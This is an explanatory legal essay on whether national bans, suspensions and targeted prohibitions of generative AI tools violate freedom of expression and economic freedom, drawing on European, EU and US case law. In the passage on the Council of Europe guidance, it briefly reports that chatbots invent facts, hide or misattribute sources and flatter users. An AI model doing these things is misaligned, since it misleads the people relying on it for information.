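# Banning generative AI tools: freedom of expression, economic freedom and the alternatives to a ban

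## What counts as a ban, and which rights it touches

On 10 January 2026 Indonesia's communications ministry blocked access to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without consent. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images "a serious violation of human rights", as Ng and Tarigan reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). By 1 February the ministry had begun to restore access with conditions, after Musk's X Corp promised in writing to prevent misuse, according to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA.

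The ministry invoked human rights, but its order also restricted them by cutting off everyone who used Grok, including people who used it to translate a letter or follow the news as well as those who made abusive images. Since 2023 governments have restricted generative AI tools over privacy, national security and sexual deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos of real people), and all of these cases involve the same tension. Whether a restriction is lawful depends largely on how much access it removes and who loses it.

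Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, using patterns in its training data. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) adds "actions", since newer systems also carry out tasks. The Council of Europe is the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the European Union. The note distinguishes the base model, the assistant that developers build from it, and the finished product that people open on a phone or computer. Here, "generative AI tool" means the finished product. Many products can use the same base model, so an order against one product may leave the others running.

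An outright ban is a rule or order that makes a whole generative AI tool unavailable to the general public, whatever people use it for. A targeted prohibition forbids one harmful use or function and leaves the rest of the tool lawful. A suspension is a temporary order that stops a service until its provider (the firm that puts it on the market) meets stated conditions. While it lasts, a suspension of the whole service denies users the same access as an outright ban. Indonesia's order against Grok was a suspension, although Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, described Indonesia and Malaysia as the first countries to "ban access" to Grok.

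### Restrictions, from the widest to the narrowest

The broadest ban blocks the whole service, so everyone in the country loses access to the tool for every purpose, as Indonesians did on 10 January 2026 and Malaysians did a day later.

An order to stop processing data can have the same result as a ban. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company itself then blocked ChatGPT there, as Liguori and Foco recount in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023). OpenAI seems to have had no other option at short notice, because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, and people's questions often contain personal data.

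Removing an app from app stores stops new downloads but can leave other access in place. The apps of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disappeared from Apple's and Google's South Korean stores on 15 February 2025. The country's privacy regulator had found that DeepSeek was not open about transferring data to third parties and was possibly collecting too much of it. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the service still worked on personal computers, according to PBS NewsHour's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). One market analysis had counted about 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January.

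The South Korean regulator seems to have deliberately stopped short of blocking DeepSeek. "A full-scale ban could be controversial before its liability is officially determined," it said in a statement quoted in Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. It recommended, rather than ordered, that DeepSeek suspend the service while making improvements, and DeepSeek accepted, Fortune (2025) reported. A company that wanted to challenge such an arrangement in court would first have to show that the state had restricted it.

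An export or access order bars a class of people from a tool and, on paper, leaves it available to everyone else. The US government issued such an order on 12 June 2026, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic.

A targeted prohibition is narrower still. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has forbidden nudification tools, which turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude or sexual image, unless the person consents (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). Some American states similarly restrict AI in particular services. Illinois, for instance, bars AI from providing mental-health treatment independently but allows some administrative and supplementary uses.

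Other measures limit who may use a tool, or where. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to keep minors off ChatGPT while the state's lawsuit against OpenAI continues. New York City's public schools banned certain generative AI for students the same month. Scribner (2026) found in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that American states generally are not trying to ban AI outright. But a narrow demand can have wider effects. Scribner noted that if the court grants Florida's request, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT or stop offering some services in the state.

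A ban that applies only to government devices or government staff is at the bottom of the scale. On 26 October 2026, Sweden's government barred its employees from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude because of concerns about the security of data processing. The state was acting as an employer deciding which software its staff may use at work, and the Swedish public lost no access. The Euronews headline, *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026), could be mistaken for news of a national block.

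This ranking is based on what each measure is meant to remove, but the effect can be wider. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the American order of June 2026 did not require a general shutdown. Yet Anthropic switched both models off for every customer and said it had to do so to comply. Someone who read only the order's wording would conclude that American users kept their access. It is sensible to consider both the intended scope and the actual effect, and to ask whether the firm had any practical way to comply without a shutdown. If it had none, the state is responsible for the loss of access.

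Duration also matters, but the ranking leaves it out. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), so they lasted 18 days. A much narrower rule with no end date may harm people more over the years than a full block that lasts three weeks.

### Absolute and qualified rights

Lawyers call any state measure that restricts the exercise of a protected right an interference, whether or not it is justified. For example, the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the nudification rule, describes that rule as a justified interference with both freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

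Some rights are absolute, which means that nothing can justify limiting them. The usual example is the prohibition of torture. A state may not torture a suspect, however many lives the answer might save. Trstenjak (2023), in *Limitations of Fundamental Rights in EU Law*, also classes human dignity and the prohibitions of inhuman or degrading treatment, slavery and forced labour as absolute. Most other rights are qualified, which means that a state may limit them if it has a good enough reason and meets the conditions the law sets.

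Freedom of expression and business freedom are qualified because people exercise them in ways that affect others. A newspaper can ruin someone's reputation with a false story, and a factory can sell food that makes its customers ill. No legal system could protect people from such harm without being able to restrict the conduct that causes it. In *Deutsches Weintor*, a 2012 case on the marketing of wine, the EU's Court of Justice held that the freedom to pursue an economic activity is not absolute and that courts must consider it in relation to its social function. In *Philip Morris*, a 2016 case on EU rules that kept certain statements off tobacco packets even when they were true, the same court accepted that the rules interfered with the manufacturers' freedom of expression but upheld them to protect public health.

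Qualified rights still have strong protection. Trstenjak argues that the law permits limits only in exceptional cases, and EU law also protects what it calls the essence of each right, a core that no public interest can override. Courts identify that core case by case. Blocking one chatbot probably leaves the essence of free expression intact if people can still use a dozen others and the rest of the internet. A ban on all generative AI would be harder to defend on this point, though no court has yet had to decide where the line falls.

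### The legal texts

Four legal instruments matter most to disputes over AI bans.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it protects | How it treats limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 10 | The 46 member states of the Council of Europe | Holding opinions; receiving and imparting information and ideas | Limits need a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and must be "necessary in a democratic society" |
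| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Articles 11 and 16 | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | Expression and information (Article 11); the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) | Article 52(1) sets the conditions for both |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 19 | States that have joined this UN treaty, Indonesia among them | Seeking, receiving and imparting information and ideas of all kinds, through any medium | Limits need a basis in law and must be necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals |
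| US Constitution, First Amendment | Federal, state and local government | Freedom of speech and of the press | The text has no limitation clause; the courts have worked out the limits |

Three of the four explicitly protect receiving information, and American courts have read the same protection into the First Amendment. This matters for chatbots because a person who asks one a question is trying to get information as much as to express anything.

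Only the Charter has a separate right to run a business. A firm that challenges a ban elsewhere has to rely on its own freedom of expression, on property rights or on some other guarantee in national law.

Article 52(1) of the Charter is the most explicit of the limitation clauses. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve either an objective of general interest that the EU recognises or the rights and freedoms of others. Where a Charter right corresponds to one in the Convention, it has at least the same meaning and scope, so case law on Article 10 of the Convention carries over to Article 11 of the Charter. The European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on generative AI when the Council of Europe drew up its guidance in March 2026, so lawyers argue from older cases about the press and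 the internet.

### The order of the questions

Malaysia's regulator called its block on Grok a "preventive and proportionate measure". In law, "proportionate" means that a measure has passed a specific series of questions. A court first asks whether the measure interferes with a protected right, and then whether the interference has a legal basis, meaning a rule clear enough to keep officials from acting arbitrarily. The proportionality test itself has four parts. The measure must have a legitimate aim, such as protecting people from sexual abuse or safeguarding their data. It must be suitable, which means only that it contributes to that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. Finally, in the balancing stage, the court weighs the measure's benefit against its harm to rights. A measure that fails at any stage is unlawful.

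Courts do not all give these stages equal attention. According to Trstenjak, the EU's Court of Justice generally examines suitability and necessity, while its Advocates General, who advise the court before it rules, tend to treat balancing as a separate step. The court's standard formula does include balancing, since it requires that a measure's disadvantages not be disproportionate to its aims. The difference could decide a case about an AI tool. If only a complete block would stop a certain kind of abuse, the block would be necessary, and users could argue only that its disadvantages for them were too great.

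American courts sort laws that restrict speech by type and apply a level of scrutiny to each, rather than following this sequence. Strict scrutiny is the harder to pass and generally applies to laws that single out speech for its content. Intermediate scrutiny applies to many laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Courts still consider many of the same questions, including whether the government could have restricted less speech, but the level they choose often decides the outcome.

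### The state's duty to protect

Governments that restrict AI tools also have a serious argument from rights, because human rights law both limits what states may do and obliges them to protect people from one another. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), an unknown person had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to obtain that person's identity from the internet provider. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated the boy's right to respect for his private life by doing too little to protect him. On this view, a government may itself be breaking the law if it knows that a popular tool is producing sexual images of children and does nothing because a block would restrict expression.

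The argument correctly shows that a ban is not unlawful simply because it conflicts with somebody's rights, but it does not show that the state must choose a ban. A duty to protect requires effective action, and the state can usually choose among several kinds. Under the Council of Europe guidance, states should address harmful and illegal content with "legitimacy, proportionality, necessity and transparency". Even where the victims' rights are absolute, the choice of means remains open to review. EU legislators defended the nudification rule by citing human dignity and the prohibition of inhuman treatment, which are both absolute, but they also argued that the rule was "closely tailored".

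## Does the ban restrict freedom of expression?

A court reviewing a ban first asks whether anyone has lost some ability to speak or to receive information. If the state closes a newspaper, the journalists clearly can no longer publish and the readers can no longer read it. A chatbot ban is harder to assess, because nobody at the company writes the answers and the software has no rights of its own. Hardly anyone claims in court that a machine can have a right to free speech, although public debate tends to get stuck on that question.

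The three claims that matter come from people and companies. Users claim a right to create and speak with the tool. Members of the public claim a right to receive information through it. The provider claims that the model's output is the company's own speech.

Suppose a man who has just moved to Germany asks a chatbot about his rights as a tenant, then has it turn his rough notes into a letter to the local newspaper. He receives information when he reads the chatbot's explanation, and he expresses himself when he sends the letter, whose readers receive his views. The chatbot's developer might argue that it is expressing itself too, because its staff trained the model and decided how it should handle questions like his.

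Lawyers dispute the company's claim most, but a ban can interfere with freedom of expression even if that claim fails. A ban on typewriters would restrict everyone who writes with one, even though the manufacturer says nothing in the letters they type. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so American law already protects some of the materials used for speech.

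People can also have a right to receive information even if the speaker has no rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad to Americans unless they asked for it. The court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any.

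### Blocked websites in Strasbourg

The closest European precedents for a blocked chatbot are several cases about blocked websites decided by the European Court of Human Rights.

*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) arose from a Turkish criminal court's order in June 2009 to block one web page, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The telecommunications directorate replied that the only way to block the page was to block all of Google Sites, a service for building websites, and the next day the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published his academic work on an unrelated Google site, could no longer reach it. He still could not reach it in April 2012, although as far as he knew the prosecution of the page's owner had ended a year earlier.

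The Strasbourg court readily found an interference with freedom of expression. It held that Google Sites was a means of exercising that freedom, and that Article 10 protects the means of dissemination as well as the content, since any restriction on the means necessarily affects people's right to receive and impart information. The block breached Article 10 because Turkish law did not authorise the closure of a whole domain over one page. The Turkish judges had also not considered whether a narrower measure would work.

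In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), three law academics complained that a court in Ankara had blocked all of YouTube in May 2008 over ten videos it found insulting to Atatürk. The government argued that the three were not victims because the order had not directly affected them. A similar objection had succeeded in *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), where the complainant was an ordinary user of two blocked music-streaming sites who could easily have found music elsewhere.

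This time the objection failed. The academics uploaded and shared material as well as watching it, and the court accepted that they had no alternative to YouTube, which carried political content that traditional media often ignored. The block was unlawful because no statute gave the Ankara court the power to order it.

*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) concerned a website that the authorities blocked unintentionally. In December 2012 Russia's drug control agency decided to block *The Rastaman Tales*, a collection of folk stories about cannabis. The telecoms regulator blocked the site's IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. This also blocked many other sites that shared the address, including Vladimir Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing.

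The court described the wholesale blocking of a website as "an extreme measure", comparable to banning a newspaper or television station. It ruled against the block on Kharitonov's site because Russian law let the regulator block an IP address without checking who else used it, and gave the other owners no notice or effective protection. A Slovak research institute that intervened in the case estimated that 97% of the roughly 6.5 million internet resources blocked in Russia by June 2017 were blocked only because they shared an address with a targeted site.

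These judgments show that a block interferes with freedom of expression, but not that blocking a whole service is always disproportionate. The court decided all three cases on the requirement of a clear legal basis and did not consider whether the blocks were necessary. Judge Paul Lemmens agreed with the result in *Cengiz* but called the reasoning a "missed opportunity", because Turkey had since passed a provision that expressly allowed the blocking of entire websites. A government with a well-drafted law could still try to justify a complete block.

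### How far a chatbot resembles a website

Much of this reasoning also applies to chatbots, which people use to receive information and to prepare things to say. In *Kharitonov* the court cited a 2016 Council of Europe recommendation that applies the conditions of Article 10 to blocks on "instant messaging or other applications" as well as websites. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, similarly wrote in its General Comment No. 34 (2011) that restrictions should generally be specific to content and that "generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems" are incompatible with the Covenant. The comment is not binding, but it matters for countries outside the European system, such as Indonesia.

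A ban could also block lawful services, as happened in Kharitonov. An order that blocks a provider's servers might also disable a translation app that runs on the same base model, even though the app's makers have done nothing wrong.

But Yıldırım lost access to finished work on his own website. A chatbot mostly produces new text for one person at a time, so blocking it usually removes little that anyone has already published. Users may still lose saved conversations and unfinished drafts.

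Yıldırım and Kharitonov also had no connection with the offending material, whereas people who used Grok for translation were customers of the service that produced the abusive images. That puts these Grok users in a position more like that of the YouTube users. *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020) may be a closer comparison still. In that case, the authorities blocked a whole website over one prohibited item and kept blocking it after the item was gone. A state that kept Grok offline after xAI had disabled the abusive function would be doing something very similar.

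Chatbots differ from YouTube mainly in being easier to replace. The Strasbourg court accepted in 2015 that YouTube was unique, and few people would say the same of any one chatbot today. Someone who occasionally used Grok to draft emails and could quickly switch to a rival looks rather like the music listener in *Akdeniz*, and the court might decide that this person was not a victim. A researcher who chose Grok because it could search posts on X would have a better case, as would a blind person who had built a working routine around one assistant's descriptions of images.

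There is also some doubt about how much protection the text itself deserves. According to the Council of Europe's guidance note, lawyers still disagree about whether Article 10 protects AI-assisted expression as fully as other human expression. It recommends looking at four things:

- how far a person directed the process, as opposed to leaving it to an automated system
- the design choices behind the tool, and the reasons for them
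- the substance of what the person is conveying
- how closely the output follows what the user meant

The tenant's letter meets these criteria well, because he supplied the facts, decided to write to the newspaper and got a text that expressed what he meant. An AI agent that posts thousands of comments overnight under invented names would meet them poorly. Most uses fall in between, and a ban on a whole tool prohibits all of them.

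The guidance also describes the benefits of these tools. People can get complicated material in simpler words or another format, and people with disabilities can turn speech into text or have software describe a picture. Journalists can search and summarise large collections of documents. But the guidance warns that chatbots invent facts, hide or misattribute their sources and flatter their users. It also cites research in which people who used AI for tasks such as thinking up products had better ideas individually, but the group's ideas became less varied, in one case by 41%.

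A government could argue that, because of these defects, a ban would improve the public's access to reliable information. That might help to justify a ban, but the ban would still interfere with freedom of expression. The state would have to justify it, just as it would have to justify closing a library that held many unreliable books.

### The American dispute over model output

The First Amendment protects "speech", so American lawyers have argued more about whether a model's output is speech at all. Those who think it is often start with computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence under arms export rules. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected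 expression. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

*Bernstein* offers chatbot companies limited support. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but stressed that they were not treating all software as expressive. Nobody writes a chatbot's answers line by line, as Bernstein wrote his program, and the billions of numbers inside a model do not convey ideas to a human reader. The case would better support a researcher who publishes the code used to train a model.

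*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is a more promising precedent for the companies. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. AI companies make comparable choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves it to an AI system to work out which posts are hateful.

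Barthold (2026), of the American think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that model output is speech and that the law should protect it like any other speech. In his view, AI firms exercise editorial control when they train and filter their models. But he says readers who dislike corporate speech can set that point aside, because restrictions on output are really restrictions on the people who want to read it. He cites *Lamont* and cases on leafleting, private possession of obscene films and access to social media.

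His strongest point is that if output had no protection at all, the government could order a chatbot to stay silent about an unpopular war, or to give only the official account of it. His precedents are less conclusive, because the leaflets, films and posts in those cases all had human authors. They show that a reader's right can survive when the sender's is weak, but they do not establish how a court should rule when nobody composed the words.

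The opposing argument starts from the lack of a human author. In a court brief, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that AI output should not count as speech because it lacks human intent and expressive purpose. On this view, a language model only generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data.

This is a serious objection to the provider's claim, because nobody at the company meant to say the sentence that appeared on the screen. It weakens the user's claim much less, because the tenant meant what his letter said. The reader's claim falls between the two. If a court decided that the words were not speech, an American reader might find it hard to assert a right to receive them. But many chatbots also search the web and summarise what people have written, so blocking them removes one way to reach human speech.

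### Garcia v. Character Technologies

These arguments came up in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who took his own life after becoming attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the app Character.AI. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. They compared conversations with the app's characters to those with video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). American courts already treat video games as protected expression.

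On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that users have a First Amendment right to receive speech and that the company could rely on that right in its defence. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

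Conway did not decide whether chatbot output is protected speech. Oddly, this left users with a right to receive something that might not be speech.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, sharply criticises the order. He thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and that the proper question is who is speaking. He says the defendants made that question harder by relying on users' rights rather than saying that they were publishing anything themselves. He suggests they did this because a company that calls itself the publisher of a chatbot's words may find it harder to defend itself when those words defame someone.

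Conway drew support from Barrett's opinion in *Moody*, but Goldman objects that one justice's hypothetical remarks are not law. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argues that the ruling was mistaken. FIRE, a free-speech group, backed an appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and finding information, and argues that whether the First Amendment protects AI output has "profound implications for free speech". An Illinois ruling that Conway did not discuss reached the opposite result on similar facts. It rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, partly because expression does not lose protection when it has features that make it engaging.

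Barthold reports that the case later settled, so Conway never had to make a final ruling. Her order was preliminary and came from one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it.

Conway's reasoning would give little support to an outright ban, even if other courts adopted it. She distinguished defects in the app from the ideas and expressions people find there. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory, because nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. If the distinction is valid, a state could require age checks or a button for reporting abuse as a matter of product design. But an order making the app unavailable would remove every lawful conversation along with the defects, and the government would still have to justify that loss under whichever level of scrutiny the court applied.

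### Whether another tool would do

In *Akdeniz* and *Cengiz* the outcome depended partly on whether the complainants could get the same thing elsewhere. For chatbots, that depends on which topics the remaining tools will discuss. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, October 2025) provides some evidence on this. It compares AI laws and chatbots and was published by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University.

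The study scored eight models on 27 questions about topics such as company policies, openness about training and support for different languages. It also gave each model 64 lawful but contentious prompts on subjects such as reproductive rights and the legacy of colonialism. Each model's overall score is a percentage of the 66 points available, 16 of which were for the prompts.

| Model (company) | Overall score | Points for the prompts, out of 16 |
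|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 65.2% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 58.6% | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58.4% | 14.6 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 57.9% | 15.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 45.8% | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 31.5% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 8.5 |

For someone who has lost access to a chatbot, the prompt results are probably more informative than the overall score, because the overall score depends heavily on company documents. Mistral's model came sixth overall but tied for second on the prompts, and DeepSeek's model did as well on the prompts as GPT-5. Every model except Alibaba's responded to at least 73% of the prompts. This suggests that, at least in 2025, most users could find another tool to discuss most controversial subjects. However, the comparison covers only text and does not show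 whether a substitute describes images well or handles a particular user's language.

A high score also does not show that a tool is safe. Grok topped this ranking three months before Indonesia blocked it. A tool that is unusually useful for lawful political speech can also be unusually bad at preventing abuse, and a ban on the whole service removes the lawful use along with the abuse.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also scored six jurisdictions on how well their laws and policies protect expression that involves generative AI. The United States came first with 93.8%, followed by the European Union (91.3%), Brazil (85.8%), South Korea (70.0%), India (58.5%) and China (12.0%). Chinese rules require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values" and state censorship. Blocking one foreign chatbot therefore limits users' expression more in China than in Brazil, because the Chinese alternatives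 carry the government's restrictions.

### Who loses what

The practical test is who loses which ability to speak or receive information, and what substitutes remain. It has to be applied to each group separately, because a ban that barely affects some people can greatly limit others.

When Indonesia blocked Grok, most users suffered a small loss because they could switch to another chatbot, but people who depended on something only Grok offered lost more. South Korea's action against DeepSeek and Sweden's rule for government staff took even less away, because people could still reach the same tools in other ways. A ban on all generative AI would leave no similar tool to switch to. People who rely on these tools to write in a second language, or to read at all, would probably suffer most.

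A substitute counts only if people can use it in practice. Another AI tool that they cannot afford, or that works badly in their language, does not replace the one they have lost. Older methods count too, but a human translator who takes a week is little help to someone who has to answer an official letter tomorrow.

A ban also affects the provider. If a court accepts that the company speaks through its model, the ban restricts the company's own freedom of expression in that country. Otherwise, the company must rely on the rights that protect business to challenge the loss of its customers there.

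## Does the ban restrict economic freedom?

If Poland banned a chatbot that a company in Dublin sells across the EU, the company would lose its Polish customers. A software firm in Warsaw whose contract-checking app runs on the same model might have to rebuild the app or withdraw it. A freelance translator in Kraków who drafts with the chatbot could still translate, but more slowly.

All three could complain of an economic loss without first proving that a chatbot's output is speech. But courts accept many more reasons for restricting trade than for restricting expression.

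### The freedom to conduct a business

Article 16 of the EU Charter protects companies as well as individuals. A company established in the EU can rely on it even if its owners are foreign, as Meta's Irish subsidiary did in a case the Court of Justice decided in May 2026. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. In *Pfleger* (2014), a case about Austrian gambling machines, the court held that a state does so when it restricts trade between member states and tries to justify the restriction. The Charter would therefore apply to the Polish ban.

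The main precedent on Article 16 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky, a pay-television company, had bought the exclusive right to show Europa League football in Austria. EU rules required Sky to let other broadcasters make short news reports from the matches, and to charge them only the extra cost of providing access to the signal. That cost was zero for the public broadcaster ORF, which could pick up the signal by satellite.

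The court held that Article 16 covers the freedom to carry on an economic activity, freedom of contract and free competition. Sky had lost some freedom of contract, since it could no longer choose its partners or set its price. But the rules were valid, because EU legislators could put the public's access to information ahead of that freedom.

The court based its lenient approach on the wording of the Charter. Article 16 recognises business freedom "in accordance with" EU law and national laws and practices, a qualification missing from the article on expression. The judges concluded that public authorities may intervene in business in many different ways, and that courts should take this into account when they apply the proportionality test. Leniency is also practical, because food hygiene rules and minimum wages restrict business too, and a government could hardly function if it had to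 justify each of them as strictly as censorship.

The 2026 case shows how much a state can demand. Under Italian law, online services that use newspaper articles must negotiate payment with the publishers. During negotiations, the services may not make the publishers' content less visible in search results. They must also hand over data on what they earn from the articles. A regulator can set the price if talks fail, and can fine companies that withhold the data. Meta argued that these rules infringed its freedom to conduct a business.

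The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026) found that the duties limited that freedom but appeared justified. Only the online services know what the articles are worth to them, so publishers bargain from a weaker position. The court required that publishers remain free to refuse permission or grant it for free, and that services pay nothing if they do not use the articles. It left the final check to the Italian court.

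The judgment also gives a test for when Article 16 applies. According to the paragraphs reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment* (2026), a measure limits business freedom if it is liable to have a "sufficiently direct and significant effect" on a firm's freedom to pursue its trade. The Dublin company would easily meet this test. The Warsaw firm probably would too if the order covered the model its app uses, but a caterer supplying lunches to the Dublin company's Polish office probably would not.

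However, a banned provider loses the whole national market, whereas Sky could still show its football and Meta could still run its platform. In *Fedesa* (1990), the court considered an outright EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. It applied the full proportionality test and upheld the ban, although some traders stood to lose a lot of money.

In the Sky and Meta cases, access to information or media freedom counted against the company. Access to information would instead support a chatbot provider's case against a ban, because the provider's customers would lose that access. The government would have to rely on other rights, such as the privacy and dignity of people whose pictures users had abused with the tool.

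### Work and property

Article 15 of the Charter protects the right to work and to pursue a freely chosen occupation. It suits individuals better than companies, but it would probably do little for the translator in Kraków, who can still work as a translator without the banned tool. A freelancer who builds customer-service assistants on the banned model for a living has a better claim, although she too could switch to another model. If a state banned all generative AI, she could no longer do this work at all.

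Article 17 protects property. In *Sky Österreich* the court held that it covers rights that have a monetary value and give their holder an established legal position, but not "mere commercial interests or opportunities", because uncertainty about those is part of doing business. According to the extracts published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, Sky signed its contract in August 2009, after the EU rules on news reports came into force, so it could not claim an established right to charge more than the rules allowed.

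The Dublin company would still own its model, its code and its servers after a Polish ban, and could use them elsewhere. In Poland it would lose mostly future sales, which are commercial opportunities. The Warsaw firm would be worse off if it had paid for software that worked only with the banned model. But it would still own the software, and Article 17 lets the state regulate the use of property in the general interest. A firm that invested after the government passed the ban would be in much the same position as Sky.

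### A national ban in the single market

A ban by one EU country must also comply with single market rules, which may well be harder for the government to overcome than Article 16. Under Article 56 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, companies established in one member state may offer services in the others. Customers have a matching right to receive those services, so the Warsaw firm could invoke the article too. A provider cannot invoke it if it serves Europe from China or the United States and has no establishment in the EU.

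Under Article 56, a state may still restrict a service for a good public reason if the measure is proportionate and does not discriminate. But the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 adds stricter conditions for online services, which almost certainly include chatbots. Under the directive, the country where a provider is established is mainly responsible for regulating its service. Another member state may intervene to protect, for example, minors, consumers or the dignity of individuals, but it must first notify the European Commission and ask the home country to act. In urgent cases it can act first and notify afterwards.

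The exception covers only measures against a particular service. In *Google Ireland* (2023) the Court of Justice held that Austria could not use it to impose general duties on a category of online platforms based in other member states. Poland could therefore try to justify an order against one chatbot that was producing sexual images of children, but it could not use the exception to apply a general ban on generative AI to providers based in Ireland. The directive does not cover data protection, so it would not stop a privacy regulator from acting under data protection law.

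Directive 2015/1535 also requires a member state that drafts a general rule aimed at online services, including a ban, to send the draft to the Commission and normally wait at least three months before adopting it. The delay gives the Commission and other governments time to object. Since *CIA Security* (1996), a case about Belgian rules on alarm systems, national courts have had to refuse to apply a technical rule that the state failed to notify as required. A company could therefore defeat a ban that was not properly notified without making any argument about rights. The duty generally doesn't cover an order addressed to a single company, because such an order is not a general rule.

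Meta raised both directives in its dispute with Italy. The Court of Justice left them out of its analysis, so the judgment gives no guidance on how they apply.

Finally, a state may lose the power to ban a tool because the EU has already regulated the subject. The AI Act sets common rules for AI systems throughout the EU. According to its first recital, it ensures their free movement and prevents member states from restricting their development, marketing and use unless the Act authorises it. The Act forbids a short list of practices, imposes duties on other systems and otherwise allows AI tools on the market. If Poland banned an ordinary chatbot because its parliament thought the Act too weak, a court would probably set the ban aside, since the EU had already decided to allow such tools.

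National governments can still restrict AI in some ways. The Act lets their authorities restrict a particular AI system that presents a risk, subject to review at EU level. It does not change data protection law or apply to national security, and it allows national rules that protect workers more than it does. Nor does it affect Sweden's rule for government staff, since any customer may decide which software to use. It is less clear how far a state may go when it has some other aim, such as protecting schoolchildren's ability to write.

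### Germany's graded test

The EU court applies one flexible test to all restrictions on business, whereas German courts apply a stricter test to more severe restrictions. The German approach comes from the *Apotheken-decision* (1958) of the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). A qualified pharmacist wanted to open a pharmacy in Traunreut, Bavaria. The authorities refused because Bavarian law allowed a new pharmacy only if it was needed and would not seriously harm existing ones.

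The pharmacist won. The court held that Article 12 of the German constitution lets legislators regulate both how people practise an occupation and whether they may enter it, but with more freedom over the first. German lawyers usually describe three steps:

| Restriction | Example | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on how people practise | Opening hours | Reasonable considerations of the public good |
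| Entry conditions a person can meet | A degree or an examination | The condition protects an important public interest and is proportionate |
| Entry conditions outside a person's control | A cap on the number of pharmacies | The barrier is imperative to protect a paramount public interest from serious danger |

The court decided the case at the third step because the pharmacist had no control over the number of pharmacies in Traunreut. The court may itself examine whether such a barrier is imperative, according to the headnotes reprinted in Juraexamen.info's *Drei-Stufen-Theorie*. It concluded that pharmacists must be free to open pharmacies without such barriers.

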